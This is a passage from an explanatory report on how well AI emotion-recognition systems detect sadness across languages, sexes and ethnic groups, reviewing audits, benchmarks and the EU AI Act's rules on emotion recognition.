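| Urdu | 71 | 49 | 35 | 23 |
| Persian | 75 | 53 | 69 | 31 |
| Bengali | 77 | 44 | 41 | 36 |
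| French | 78 | 35 | 57 | 31 |
| German | 80 | 40 | 90 | 2 |

English and Mandarin are the only two of these languages that all four models were designed to support, yet they have some of the lowest scores. All four models recognised sadness more often in Amharic, Bengali and Urdu than in English. The likely reason is that the English and Mandarin clips come from podcasts, where people rarely sound as sad as actors do, and were labelled by annotators. Zhao and colleagues warn that the effects of language and recording type cannot be separated in their data. They also found that similarities in the models' internal activity matched the difference between acted and natural speech at least as closely as they matched how related the languages are.

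The type of recording does not fully explain these differences. The Polish and German clips both come from scripted, acted corpora, but Audio Flamingo 3 recognised 8% of the sad Polish clips and 90% of the sad German ones. It recognised 97% of the neutral Polish clips and no more than 11% of those for any other emotion, so it probably labelled nearly all the Polish clips as neutral. The German score may be too high because the German corpus, EmoDB, has been public since 2005, and the model could have memorised its clips in training. Christop and Czajka (2025), in *CAMEO*, suspect such contamination in two other audio-language models, which did far better on a few well-known corpora than on the rest.

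A hit rate can also be similar across languages without being good. Qwen2.5-Omni's scores for sadness range from 32% to 53%, the narrowest range of the four models. But its accuracy across all five categories averages only 29%, where guessing would give 20%, and a model that answered "sad" for two in five clips regardless of their content would get similar sadness scores. Zhao and colleagues don't report how often the models labelled other clips as sad, so it is hard to tell whether Qwen2.5-Omni recognises sadness or just answers "sad" often. MiniCPM-o 4.5 labelled 99% of neutral clips correctly, but its poor scores for everything else suggest that it answered "neutral" for most clips.

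The study mainly looked for neurons inside the models that respond to particular emotions. The researchers estimated that, on average, 43% of the sadness-related activity in the most selective neurons was common to all the languages, and the rest was specific to a language or corpus. Switching off neurons identified from several languages together also made the models worse at recognising the matching emotions in languages not used to find those neurons. This resembles dialect theory, which describes a common core with local variations, although some of the variation here surely comes from differences between studio recordings and podcasts.

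Most multilingual benchmarks do not report sadness by language. Christop and Czajka tested four models on 13 corpora in eight languages. They scored each emotion with F1, which combines the hit rate with the share of answers that are right and runs from 0 to 1. Sadness had the highest average of the seven main emotions, at a modest .27, perhaps because slow, monotonous speech is a fairly stable cue. The best model, Qwen2-Audio, scored .34 in English, .33 in German, .19 in Italian and .18 in Polish, but these scores average over all emotions, so sadness may not follow the same order.

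The score tables in *VoxEmo* also average over emotions. Zhang and colleagues included settings for cross-language tests in their software but left the results out of the paper for lack of space. They found that scores depended heavily on the wording of the prompt. They tried five versions on Qwen2-Audio, and on 11 of the 35 corpora the best version beat the worst by more than 20 points of F1 (on a scale of 0 to 100). Asking the model to transcribe the words first lowered its score by 47 points on CREMA-D, in which actors speak the same English sentences in every emotion, but raised it on six of the seven natural corpora. The exception was Urdu, and Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the models' limited exposure to the language.

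*Audio System One Model* (2026) introduces a small model that answers written questions about a voice, and compares it with audio-language models on 21 corpora in 13 languages. The small model was clearly better when the words carried no emotion. When the words did carry emotion, the audio-language models relied mainly on them. This could create a gap between users even if their voices were equally easy to read, because the words would help the model more when someone says "my mother died last week" in English than in a language it processes poorly.

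### Gender, accent and other groups

In *Testing Correctness, Fairness, and Robustness of Speech Emotion Recognition Models*, Derington, Wierstorf and colleagues (2023) compiled 2,029 tests and ran them on eleven emotion-recognition models, all trained on the English MSP-Podcast corpus. Several of the tests check for differences between groups of speakers.

| Group | Material | A model passes if |
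|---|---|---|
| Accent | 31 accents, ten speakers each, reading the same English paragraph | each emotion's share of the labels is within 22.5 points of the share for all speakers |
| Language | 2,000 clips each in German, English, Spanish, French, Italian and Mandarin | the same shares are within 10 points |
| Sex | Two English corpora with emotion labels | the hit rate for each emotion is within 17.5 points of the overall hit rate |
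| Pitch | Speakers with low, medium and high voices, with emotion labels | the hit rate for each emotion is within 22.5 points of the overall hit rate |

The accent test measures false sadness by having everyone read the same paragraph. If a model labels Vietnamese speakers as sad much more often than Spanish speakers, the likely cause is the accent. The test needs no emotion labels, so auditors don't have to decide whose annotators to trust. It cannot measure missed sadness, because nobody in the recordings is trying to sound sad.

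All eleven models passed at least 88% of the fairness tests, but the tests are lenient. To set the limits, Derington and colleagues simulated 1,000 models that answer at random and took the largest difference between groups that arose by chance. This protects developers from false accusations, but with only ten speakers per accent it also lets large differences through. Each test also compares a group with everyone pooled, not with another group. A model could pass even if its hit rates for sadness differed by almost 35 points between men and women with equal numbers of sad clips. The 22-point gap between the German and Indonesian listeners in Scherer's study would easily pass. The limit on the share of "sad" answers that are right is tighter, at 7.5 points, and would catch some of these cases. Derington and colleagues say that a pass does not prove a model fair.

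The two models that passed the most fairness tests for emotion categories (99% each) were the least accurate, with average hit rates of 44% and 46% over four emotions. WavLM, the most accurate at 64%, passed the fewest (90%). With eleven models this is only suggestive, but it makes sense, because if a model rarely recognises sadness in any group, its hit rates for sadness can't differ much between groups.

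Derington and colleagues conclude that most of the models have slight language biases. They report percentages of tests passed and put the details on a companion website, so the article does not show whether any failures concern sadness. Sadness comes up only in a test with synthetic speech, in which a neutral voice spoke sentences with positive, neutral or negative wording. Six of the models labelled English sentences as sad less often when the words were positive and more often when they were negative.

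Most of the models failed more than half of the tests with background noise, and coughs and sneezes shifted their answers towards happiness, perhaps because they resemble laughter. One model pretrained on 128 languages was much less robust than a similar one pretrained on 23. Derington and colleagues suspect that this is because all its telephone recordings came from one collection of 17 African and Asian languages, so recording type was tied to language in training. If they are right, adding languages to a model can cause problems when the new recordings are of a different kind.

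Lin, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Emo-bias*, found that models recognised emotions slightly better overall in women than in men. The choice of pretrained network had little effect on this gap, but differences in how often men and women expressed each emotion in the training data had a large effect. This suggests that if most of the sad voices in a corpus belong to women, a model can treat a female voice as a sign of sadness, and will then tend to miss sadness in men and label women as sad when they are not.

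Detecting this requires data on both kinds of error, and *EMO-Debias* (2025), a successor, measures both. According to the survey *Toward Fair Speech Technologies* (2026), *EMO-Debias* compares hit rates and false-alarm rates for men and women, varies the gender balance of the training data, and checks whether remedies such as giving some training examples more weight lower accuracy when they reduce the gaps. The survey's account gives no figures for sadness.

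*Charting 15 years of progress in deep learning for speech emotion recognition* (2025) scores each speaker separately before comparing them. This would catch cases that an average for all women conceals, such as the actress in the nine-country study whose voice sounded sad whatever she expressed. Age has had less attention. The fairness tests by Derington and colleagues do not include it. MSP-Podcast and other corpora supply the labelled speech that a test of age would need, but not the speakers' ages.

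### How the gaps compare with those of listeners

The experiment by Han and colleagues has the balanced design described earlier, so the same three formulas apply. These are the effects for sadness, in points, with the higher-scoring group named:

| Perceivers | Perceiver effect | Expresser effect | Match effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listeners | German +12 | German +3 | +1 |
| Models | Chinese-trained +30 | German +33 | +30 |

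The match effect for the listeners is close to the 3 to 11 points in the earlier balanced studies of the voice. For the models it is 30 points, but one combination, the German-trained model with Mandarin speech, produces all three of their large effects. Listeners typically do a few points worse with a foreign language, whereas a model may do no worse or may become unusable, and the developer may not know which until somebody tests it.

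The listeners and the model also made different kinds of errors. The foreign listeners mostly mistook sadness for neutral speech, and the students in Jakarta also confused it with fear, another unpleasant emotion. The German-trained model labelled more than a quarter of the sad Mandarin clips as happy, while German listeners made that mistake in only 3% of their answers. Such a model would be worse at identifying distressed customers than foreign listeners who don't understand the language.

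Scherer's division between Western and non-Western groups does not apply to the speakers, since none of the four models did noticeably worse with speakers from outside Europe. With the two podcast corpora left out, Kimi-Audio recognised sadness in 59% of clips in the five European languages and 71% in the other five. The averages were 39% and 46% for Qwen2.5-Omni, 9% and 23% for MiniCPM-o 4.5, and 41% in both groups for Audio Flamingo 3. This agrees with the 2011 review, in which Western listeners recognised sadness more often in non-Western voices than in Western ones, but both comparisons rest on a few recordings per language and on hit rates alone.

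Models and listeners are most alike in how much their results depend on the recordings. Kimi-Audio's hit rate for sadness ranges from 30% to 80% across the 12 corpora, and home listeners' hit rate ranged from 39% to 80% across the studies in Scherer's review. The drop from acted speech to podcasts also resembles the drop from posed to spontaneous sad faces among the Dutch and Chinese viewers. A 30-point gap between two countries' corpora is therefore weak evidence of a difference between their people, unless the recordings were made in the same way.

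## Tests of facial-expression systems across ethnic groups and countries

Like speech systems, facial-expression systems learn from examples that people have labelled. Xu, White and colleagues (2020), in *Investigating Bias and Fairness in Facial Expression Recognition*, describe a typical classifier. A program aligns each picture and crops it to a face of 100 by 100 pixels. A neural network reduces the pixels to 512 numbers, and its last layer turns these into a probability for each of seven expressions (anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness, surprise and neutral).

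Training adjusts the network to reduce a penalty. The penalty for each picture is −log p, where p is the probability the network gave to the picture's label. For a picture labelled "sad", the penalty is .36 if p is .70 and 2.30 if p is .10. The network learns whatever visual patterns separate the pictures labelled sad from the others, without being given a definition of sadness. Every picture counts equally, so getting the common kinds of picture right reduces the total penalty most.

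### The pictures and the people in them

The oldest image sets contain posed photographs. JAFFE, from 1998, shows ten Japanese women making the expressions that researchers asked for. Each label therefore records the expression the woman intended, and the expressions tend to be clear. Later developers wanted more variety, and for sets such as AffectNet and RAF-DB they took pictures from the web and had annotators label them. Video sets often use films. DFEW has 16,372 film clips, so the people in it are mostly actors, though they are moving rather than holding a pose. Human viewers found sadness far harder to recognise in spontaneous video than in standardised photographs, so a high score on photographs is weak evidence of how well a system would do with a webcam.

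Web images are also less natural than their reputation suggests. Khan and Stinson (2025), in *Auditing Facial Emotion Recognition Datasets for Posed Expressions and Racial Bias*, examined about 380 pictures each from AffectNet and RAF-DB, and judged 46.5% of the AffectNet sample and 35.3% of the RAF-DB sample to be posed. They used rough criteria for posing: smiles without raised cheeks, recognisable actors, plain studio backgrounds, and people looking straight into the camera under bright artificial light. The percentages do not describe the full sets, because Khan and Stinson drew equal numbers of pictures for each emotion, whereas happy faces dominate both sets.

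In the part of RAF-DB that Xu and colleagues used, 77.4% of the people are Caucasian, 15.5% Asian and 7.1% African American. Only 4% of the faces that Khan and Stinson sampled had the darkest skin tones, which was too few for them to check whether annotators had labelled those faces differently.

The general-purpose models described below learn from much larger collections of web pictures and captions. *Unmasking LAION-5B* (2026) looked for links between emotion and demographic group in one such collection, using software to estimate both. The links were weak overall. Women were over-represented among happy faces and men among angry ones, older people were under-represented among sad ones, and the results for race varied with the model used. This variation is a reason for caution about the method, because an emotion classifier with a racial bias would create a pattern that is not in the pictures.

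### Negative emotions on neutral and smiling faces

Besides missing sadness, a system can report a negative emotion in somebody who shows none, and early audits of commercial services mostly looked for this error. Rhue (2018), in *Racial Influence on Automated Perceptions of Emotions*, ran 400 official portraits of professional basketball players through Face++ and Microsoft's Face API. The players were similar in age, build and dress, and all looked at the camera. On average, Face++ scored Black players as twice as angry as white players, and Microsoft's service scored them as three times as contemptuous.

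In an article for The Conversation, Rhue compared two smiling players with almost the same Face++ smile scores (48.7 and 48.1 out of 100). Face++ rated the Black player 27% angry and the white player 0.13% angry. The gap in anger scores persisted when Rhue controlled for smiling. The gap in Microsoft's contempt scores appeared when expressions were ambiguous and disappeared as smiles widened. Rhue's results concern anger and contempt, not sadness, and nobody had independently labelled the players' expressions.

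Kyriakou, Kleanthous and colleagues tested services from Amazon, Google and Microsoft on 990 labelled, posed photographs of Black and white people from the Chicago Face Database (*Emotion-based Stereotypes in Image Analysis Services*, 2020). Amazon's service gave angry Black men an average anger score of 58 out of 100 and angry white men 39. Microsoft's gave them .42 and .18 on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers connect this with the stereotype of the angry Black man, but all these men were posing anger, so the higher scores were also more accurate. Higher anger scores for Black people who were not posing anger would be better evidence of a stereotype. Only Amazon's service produced such a difference, for happy Black women, and it was tiny (2.3 against 0.8 out of 100). Google's service showed no significant differences.

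No service's scores for the 380 neutral faces differed significantly between Black and white people, and none gave women's faces significantly higher sadness scores than men's. Individual results could still be badly wrong. Microsoft's service gave one Black woman's neutral face .57 for sadness and .43 for neutral. Amazon's gave one white woman's neutral face 62 for sad and 33 for calm, while Microsoft's rated the same face neutral with 94% confidence. The photographs included no sad expressions, so the audit could not measure how often the services missed sadness.

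Human viewers also have trouble with neutral faces. People who rated the *Toronto Ethnically Diverse face database* labelled neutral faces correctly 68% of the time, compared with 90% for open-mouthed smiles. Ethnicity had no significant effect on these scores.

The audit by Khan and Stinson is more recent and covers more groups. They took one leading classifier trained on RAF-DB and another trained on AffectNet, and ran both on FairFace, a set of 108,000 photographs labelled by the race annotators perceived. They then judged whether people in pictures classified as angry, sad, contemptuous or disgusted were smiling or had neutral faces. The last column below shows what remains after subtracting the smiling and neutral faces.

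| Observed race | Smiling (%) | Neutral (%) | Neither (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 23.4 | 32.7 | 43.9 |
| Latino | 29.8 | 42.7 | 27.5 |
| Southeast Asian | 37.7 | 41.6 | 20.7 |
| East Asian | 35.6 | 47.8 | 16.6 |
| Black | 33.0 | 51.2 | 15.8 |
| Indian | 35.2 | 53.9 | 10.9 |

Only the people in the last column could have been showing a negative expression. If Khan and Stinson judged the faces correctly, a negative label was wrong at least 56% of the time for white people and at least 89% of the time for Indian people. The differences from white people were statistically significant for every group in the table, except for the difference in Latino people's smiles. The table leaves out Middle Eastern people because the paper gives no smiling figure for them, but 51.4% of their faces were neutral.

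These percentages, though, are the share of negative labels that were wrong, not the chance that a smiling or neutral person gets a negative label. Suppose a classifier wrongly gives a negative label to 4% of smiling or neutral people in each of two groups of 1,000, and correctly labels everyone with a negative expression. If 100 people in the first group have a negative expression, 36 of the group's 136 negative labels are wrong, or 26%. If only 50 people in the second group do, 38 of 88 are wrong, or 43%. The error rate for smiling or neutral people is the same in both groups, yet the gap is as wide as most of those in the table. The audit is strong evidence that these classifiers give unreliable negative labels, but weaker evidence that the unreliability comes from how they treat race. It also pools sadness with three other emotions.

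### Missed sadness

Xu and colleagues trained their network on 11,512 RAF-DB pictures and measured its hit rates on 2,876 others. Its hit rate for sadness was 63%, and it rose to 73% when they added slightly cropped, tilted and mirrored copies of the training pictures. The hit rate for happiness, the most common label, was 94%. The table below gives the average of the seven hit rates for each racial group. The second version of the network was also trained to make the 512 numbers useless for guessing a person's race, sex or age.

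| Group | Sad faces in the test | Standard network (%) | Network trained to ignore group (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caucasian | 291 | 74.7 | 75.6 |
| African American | 30 | 76.3 | 76.6 |
| Asian | 65 | 67.8 | 70.4 |

The network did worst with Asian faces and slightly better with African American faces than with Caucasian ones. African Americans were the smallest group in the training pictures, so under-representation cannot fully explain the differences. The African American average is also unreliable because the test contained only five fearful African American faces. One more correct answer among them would raise the group's average by 2.9 points, which is more than its lead over the Caucasian group. Adding the altered copies to the training pictures raised the average for African American women from 62% to 88% but lowered it for African American men from 77% to 66%, and such large changes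 in opposite directions look like noise.

Xu and colleagues do not give hit rates for sadness by race, and their test set was too small to estimate them precisely. With 30 sad African American faces and a hit rate near 73%, the 95% margin of error is about 16 points either way. A difference in hit rate between African American and Caucasian faces would have to be about 17 points to be statistically significant. An ordinary test set can therefore miss gaps in sadness recognition that would matter a great deal to users. The age gaps were larger than the racial ones. The standard network averaged 61% for people over 70 and 75% for those aged 20 to 39, although only 92 test pictures showed someone over 70.

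A comparison between countries gives a result like the one for German and Mandarin speech. *Convolutional neural networks reveal differences in action units of facial expressions* trained some networks on a Swedish set of faces and others on a Japanese set. Each network was highly accurate on its own set but less accurate on the other, often confusing particular pairs of expressions. The networks also relied on different facial movements. This fits the idea of dialects in expression, but each country contributed only one set, so the result could also come from differences in how the two research teams instructed and photographed people.

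Test pictures can also differ in difficulty, for people as well as software. In *The Development of Emotion Recognition Skills from Childhood to Adolescence*, about 300 children and adolescents recognised sadness in 85% of African American faces, 78% of Caucasian, 61% of Latino and 57% of Asian ones. If a classifier had the same hit rates on these photographs, an auditor might well accuse it of bias against Asian users. But the photographs may show sadness less clearly in some groups, or the viewers may have been less familiar with Asian faces. A balanced design would help distinguish these explanations.

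### Vision-language models

Many developers now send a picture to a vision-language model, a chatbot-style model that accepts images, and ask which emotion it shows, instead of training a special classifier. According to *Reading Smiles* (2025), these models learn from general collections of images and text without specific training in emotion, yet some can identify basic emotions.

Large language models do well on posed photographs. *Evaluating the Performance of Large Language Models in Identifying Human Facial Emotions* tested GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Experimental and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 672 pictures of 43 actors from NimStim, a standard set of posed expressions. According to EMHIC Global's *Can AI Read Human Emotions?*, they were right 86%, 84% and 74% of the time, respectively. The first two matched human viewers overall. Accuracy did not differ significantly by the actors' race or sex, but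 with 43 actors, each racial group contains only a few people, and a test that combines all emotions could easily miss a racial gap in one of them.

Fainter expressions gave worse results, particularly for sadness. Tae, Park and Choi (2026), in *Do Vision Language Models See Emotions Like Humans?*, tested six models on 1,440 artificial faces. They generated 240 neutral faces, split equally between Black, Caucasian and Korean people and between men and women, then used an image-editing model to make angry, disgusted, fearful, happy and sad versions of each. This method keeps the person, clothing and lighting the same across emotions and balances the groups exactly, which no collection of web pictures does.

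Four models that answered directly recognised between 9% and 27% of the sad faces. Guessing among six answers would give 17%, so the worst did worse than chance, because they tended to call sad faces neutral. The two models that reasoned at length before answering, Qwen3-VL and Gemini 2.5 Flash, recognised 55% to 58%. Gemini 2.5 Flash was about 89% accurate on a subset of pictures covering all the emotions, so a model can score well overall and still recognise sadness poorly. It is unclear whether the reasoning helped. When the researchers tried to switch it off in Gemini, accuracy barely changed (from 89.5% to 89.1%), but the model still did some reasoning.

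Tae and colleagues cite earlier analyses in which classifiers labelled 29% of the sad pictures in AffectNet as neutral, and 1,328 of the 7,206 sad pictures in another web collection, FER-2013. When a system makes this mistake, it reports nothing unusual to the user. Foreign listeners also mistook sad voices for neutral ones.

The racial gaps were smaller than the gaps between emotions. Accuracy across all six categories differed between racial groups by 3.9 points in the commercial models and by 4.8 to 9.4 points in the smaller, downloadable ones, and the patterns varied from model to model. A Google model generated the expressions and another Google model was among those tested, so the test partly measures agreement between related products. The test shows whether a model reads the same drawn expression equally well on different faces, but it cannot show whether the model can recognise sadness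 as Koreans express it, because a generated Korean face has whatever expression the image model drew. The 1,000 raters, all Korean, judged how pleasant and how excited each face looked but not which emotion it showed, so there is no human accuracy rate to compare with the models'.

The best available figures for newer models, from mid-2026, come from a small benchmark by AIMultiple, a market-research firm, which showed images to 12 models and asked for a one-word answer. GPT-5.6 Luna scored 53%, Claude Fable 5 63% and Claude Sonnet 5 64%, but these differences are too small to rank the models reliably. For one picture labelled "fear", the models answered "sadness" 47 times out of 60. AIMultiple points out that when models from different companies agree this strongly, the label may well be wrong. The benchmark was far too small to compare groups of people.

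Kamruzzaman, Cercas Curry and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing Race, Feeling Bias*, isolated the effect of a person's apparent identity. They paired 2,100 short descriptions of emotional events from a survey by Scherer and Harald Wallbott with 400 neutral faces from the Chicago Face Database, and asked four open models which emotion the person pictured would feel. Since the faces were neutral and the events were the same for everyone, a fair model should give the same answers for every group.

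When the prompt named a race and sex and included no picture, the models output "anger" about 39% more often for Black people than for Asian people. With a picture and no racial label, the racial differences were smaller, though the models could identify the race of 77% of the faces when prompted to. Sex affected the outputs in both conditions. With pictures alone, the models attributed sadness to women more often than to men in all four racial groups, and among Black women, more often to those with lighter skin. A customer-service program that gives the model a written ethnicity field along with the picture could therefore add a bias that would be mostly absent with the picture alone.

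### Measuring expressions in many countries

Most of these audits compare ethnic groups using photographs from one country or artificial faces. Two large projects have used machine learning to study expressions in many countries. *Sixteen facial expressions occur in similar contexts worldwide* (Cowen, Keltner and colleagues, 2021) analysed six million public videos from 144 countries. It used one neural network to detect 16 kinds of facial expression, then measured how often each appeared in contexts such as weddings and sporting events. Each expression had its own pattern of contexts, and these patterns were 70% the same across 12 regions of the world.

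This is impressive evidence that expressions are linked to similar situations everywhere, but it does not show that the network recognises each expression equally well in every region. Suppose it detects sadness in 40% of funeral videos, 10% of videos of lost matches and 2% of wedding videos from one region, and in 20%, 5% and 1% from another. The two patterns correlate perfectly, but the network detects half as much sadness in the second region. People there may show less sadness, or the network may miss half of what they show.

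The network also applies one standard to everyone. According to ZME Science, its training labels came from English speakers in India, so it learned what looks sad to them. In Scientific American, Lisa Feldman Barrett similarly warned against building raters' beliefs into such measurements. Cowen told the magazine that "we don't know what somebody's feeling based on their facial muscle movements".

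Brooks, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Deep learning reveals what facial expressions mean to people in different cultures*, handled the problem of labels better. They asked 5,833 people in China, Ethiopia, India, South Africa, the United States and Venezuela (Brooks, 2024, *Publication in iScience*) to imitate expressions from 4,659 photographs and to rate each expression on 48 emotions and mental states in their own language. A neural network then learned to predict the meaning that people in each country gave to a facial movement, while ignoring the person's appearance, and found 28 distinct dimensions of meaning.

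Such a network could allow for a movement suggesting sadness more strongly in one country than in another. But the people in the study made the movements because they were asked to imitate photographs, so the study shows, for instance, what a lowered mouth means to Ethiopians but not how often sad Ethiopians lower their mouths. Predicting the average rating of many people is also much easier than judging one person correctly.

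Many of the researchers have a commercial interest in the result. Several researchers on the 2021 study worked at Google. Cowen, Brooks and others on the 2024 study worked at Hume AI, which sells software for measuring expressions. *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures*, discussed earlier, also involved both companies. *Are emotional expressions universal?* (Brooks, 2024), a post on Hume's blog, connects the company's products with findings that faces and vocal bursts (wordless sounds such as laughs and sighs) have largely shared meanings worldwide. This does not make the findings wrong, but a company that sells one product in many countries benefits if expressions are similar. A buyer should also ask for hit rates and false-sadness rates in each country.

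### Voice and face from the same person

A fair comparison of voice and face requires the same people, moments, answer options and reference labels. CREMA-D, the public collection of acted clips described earlier, meets these conditions. Its human raters identified the actor's intended emotion more often from silent video (58%) than from sound alone (41%), as in most of the smaller comparisons from Scherer's laboratory. The CREMA-D figures average over all six emotion categories.

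Software may not follow the same order, because it does not seem to share the raters' difficulty with these voices. In the *VoxEmo* benchmark, Qwen2-Audio's score on CREMA-D fell by 47 points when it had to transcribe the words first, so it must have scored at least 47 out of 100 from the sound alone without that instruction. The raters scored 41%. The two numbers come from different scoring methods, however, and the model may have encountered the clips in training.

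Separate tests of voices and faces do not show whether software recognises sadness better from the voice or the face. Kimi-Audio's hit rates for sad voices ranged from 30% to 80%, and the hit rates for sad faces reported above range from 9% to 73%. These ranges overlap widely, and the tests used entirely different materials. The answer probably also differs between products, because it depends on how much labelled speech and how many labelled pictures the developer used, whereas people get plenty of practice with both voices and faces.

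General-purpose models that accept sound and video make direct comparisons easier, because one model can judge every version of a clip. Piterman, Dery and colleagues (2025) used this approach in *When the Body Speaks and the Tone Echoes* to compare how three Gemini models and people answered multiple-choice questions about recordings of voices and moving bodies.

Combining voice and face can also introduce errors that neither produces alone. *Visual Interference in Speech Evaluation* (2026) paired identical recordings of native speakers with different faces. For the English recordings, most of the commercial models labelled the accent non-native when the face was Asian. The study tested judgements of accent and competence, not emotion, but a face could also change how sad a model rates a voice. Scoring the voice and the face separately would not detect this effect.

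## Where emotion recognition is used and what testing the rules require

The harm done by missing sadness, or detecting it wrongly, depends on how the reading is used. Call-centre software analyses the customer's tone, pitch and volume. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) describes two typical purposes for it, measuring satisfaction for statistics and deciding when to pass a caller to a human agent, for example when she sounds angry. A system built to detect anger favours loud customers, so a sad customer may wait longer for an agent. Sad people tend to speak slowly and quietly, and listeners who miss the sadness mostly hear a neutral voice.

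Budapest Bank used emotion-recognition software to analyse recordings of customer calls and rank them, so that staff could call dissatisfied customers back. In 2022 the Hungarian data protection authority fined the bank 250 million forints, in part because it had not properly told customers about the analysis.

The Commission's draft also describes a smart watch that uses voice and heart rate to tell its wearer whether she is sad, curious, happy or bored, and then suggests ways to feel better. Such a device may struggle to tell sadness from boredom, because both tend to lower the voice. Amazon's Halo wristband, sold from 2020 to 2023, was simpler and rated its wearer's voice for energy and positivity. A sad voice and a tired one could easily get the same scores.

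Other companies, including Sonde Health and Ellipsis Health, have developed software that screens for depression from short voice samples. A missed case can leave an ill person without help, and a false alarm can send a healthy person to a doctor unnecessarily. Depression often involves sadness, but some patients mainly feel numb or exhausted, so a high hit rate for sad voices does not show that a program can detect depression. To show that, a maker would need to test the program against doctors' diagnoses rather than the emotions that actors intended or annotators perceived.

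### Microsoft's withdrawal

In June 2022 Microsoft announced that it would remove emotion inference from its face service, which Rhue and then Kyriakou and colleagues had audited. Natasha Crampton, its chief responsible AI officer, gave three reasons: scientists do not agree on what emotions are, inferring them raises privacy concerns, and the inferences do not generalise well across uses, regions and demographic groups. Microsoft closed the function to new customers at once and to existing ones a year later, but kept it for accessibility uses such as Seeing AI, an app that describes the surroundings to blind people.

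Despite the withdrawal, developers can still use a general vision-language model to recognise emotions, although such models missed many of the sad faces in tests by Tae and colleagues. The seller of a dedicated emotion service chooses which emotions to offer and can test each of them, but the maker of a general model may never have intended it to recognise sadness. The testing then has to be done by the company that uses the model that way.

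### What EU law counts as emotion recognition

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, sets rules according to how risky a use is. It defines an emotion recognition system as an AI system whose purpose is to identify or infer people's emotions or intentions from their biometric data. Biometric data includes measurements of the voice, face, posture or gait, even if nobody uses them to identify the person.

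A program that reads only the transcript of a call falls outside this definition because it uses no biometric data, even if it concludes that the caller is sad. Companion chatbots are a borderline case. The European Commission does not class language-based ones as high-risk in themselves, but one that infers emotions from voice or video calls may be high-risk. This distinction between text and voice fits poorly with the evidence that audio-language models rely mainly on the words when the words carry emotion. A product that takes in sound and one that reads only transcripts could make the same mistakes with the same speakers, but only the first would meet the definition.

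Physical states such as pain and fatigue are not emotions under the Act. A camera used to detect drowsiness in drivers is therefore not an emotion recognition system, unless it is also used to detect emotions such as anger or sadness. Affectiva, which the Swedish eye-tracking company Smart Eye bought in 2021, offered carmakers software to detect both drowsiness and emotions such as joy and anger.

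Merely observing an expression does not count as emotion recognition either. In the Commission's example, a broadcaster may track how often its newsreaders smile. Software may also detect a raised voice or a whisper, as long as nobody uses this to infer an emotion. A product meant to find sad customers still counts if it reports "slow, flat speech" instead of "sadness". The Commission also treats an "angry attitude" as an emotion, so a vendor cannot avoid the rules by calling anger an attitude.

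Lawmakers explained their distrust of the technology in a recital, one of the non-binding paragraphs at the start of an EU law that give its reasons. The Commission repeats in its draft that expression varies "considerably across cultures and situations and even within a single individual", and that the systems have limited reliability, lack specificity and generalise poorly. Barrett and colleagues made the same objections in their review of facial expressions. For sadness, the evidence that expression varies with situation and individual is stronger than the evidence that it varies with culture, which had mostly small effects in the balanced studies.

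### The ban in workplaces and schools

*AI Act*, the European Commission's overview of the law, lists emotion recognition in workplaces and education institutions among nine banned practices. The ban covers both selling and using systems for this purpose. *Recital 44* explains that these systems could lead to unfavourable treatment of individuals or whole groups. Employees and pupils are also in a poor position to refuse.

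The EU ban on emotion recognition in the workplace has exceptions only for medical and safety reasons. According to Wolters Kluwer's *The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies in the Workplace*, the ban applies only when four conditions all hold, so a product that doesn't meet all four is not covered. The European Commission published its interpretation in February 2025 as *Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*, which name sadness among the emotions concerned, according to the law firm Freshfields.

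In its guidelines, the Commission reads the medical exception as covering therapeutic use of approved medical devices, but not general monitoring of stress. An employer may not install a system to detect burnout or depression among its workers, even to help them. This part of the ban probably matters most for sadness, because concern for employees' mental health is the most sympathetic reason to look for it.

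HCAMag's *EU's new AI Act restricts emotion recognition systems in workplaces* gives more of the Commission's examples. A supermarket may not use cameras to track whether its employees are happy. An employer may not infer the emotional tone of a hybrid team from video calls, or use emotion recognition during recruitment and probation. Personal training is an exception if the results do not reach the people who make personnel decisions.

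A call centre may not use webcams and voice analysis to track its agents' emotions, but it may analyse the customer's emotions on the same call. Software that scores the whole recording has to separate the two voices first, and if it mistakes the agent's voice for the customer's, the analysis could break the rules.

Some makers had changed their products before the ban. HireVue, whose software scored recorded job interviews, announced in January 2021 that it had stopped analysing candidates' faces. If such software wrongly labelled a candidate as sad, an employer could easily take that for a lack of enthusiasm. The best-known case in schools comes from Hangzhou, China, where a secondary school in 2018 tried cameras that scanned the class every 30 seconds and sorted pupils' expressions into categories, including sad. The EU now bans such systems in schools unless they serve a medical or safety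 purpose.

The ban took effect on 2 February 2025, and authorities could impose penalties from 2 August 2025. About a year after the ban began, the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* reported that no authority had announced any action over a prohibited practice, and that responsibility for enforcement was split among many national bodies.

### High-risk systems and the dates

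Outside workplaces and schools, the Act permits emotion recognition but classes it as high-risk, so makers will have to meet requirements on data, testing and documentation. The Commission's draft applies this classification to the call-centre software, the smart watch, a system that measures players' reactions to a video game, and cameras that gauge the mood of a concert crowd. The watch counts even though it shows its result only to the wearer. A police body camera that flags an "aggressive posture" also counts, because it infers anger.

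Makers have few ways to avoid the high-risk classification. Having a person check the results does not change it, nor does splitting the work between several programs, because the Commission assesses the combination. The Act lets a maker exempt a system that performs only a narrow or preparatory task, unless the system profiles people. Scoring individual callers' emotions will probably count as profiling.

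The Commission published the draft guidelines on 19 May 2026 and took comments until 23 June. They are not binding, but Jones Day expects national authorities to use them as a benchmark (*Draft EU Guidelines Clarify When AI Systems Are High-Risk*, 2026).

In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the high-risk requirements for stand-alone systems by 16 months. Its preamble gives late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities as the reasons.

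| Rule | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Ban on emotion recognition in workplaces and education | 2 February 2025 |
| Duty to tell people that a system is reading their emotions | 2 August 2026 |
| Requirements for stand-alone high-risk systems, including emotion recognition | 2 December 2027 |
| The same requirements for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| The same requirements for older systems meant for public authorities | 2 August 2030 |

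According to the introductory note to *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council of June 13, 2024*, the duty to inform falls on the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. In December 2026, a company in the EU may therefore analyse a customer's voice for sadness if it tells her and complies with data protection law. The Act does not yet require the maker to have tested the software on voices like hers.

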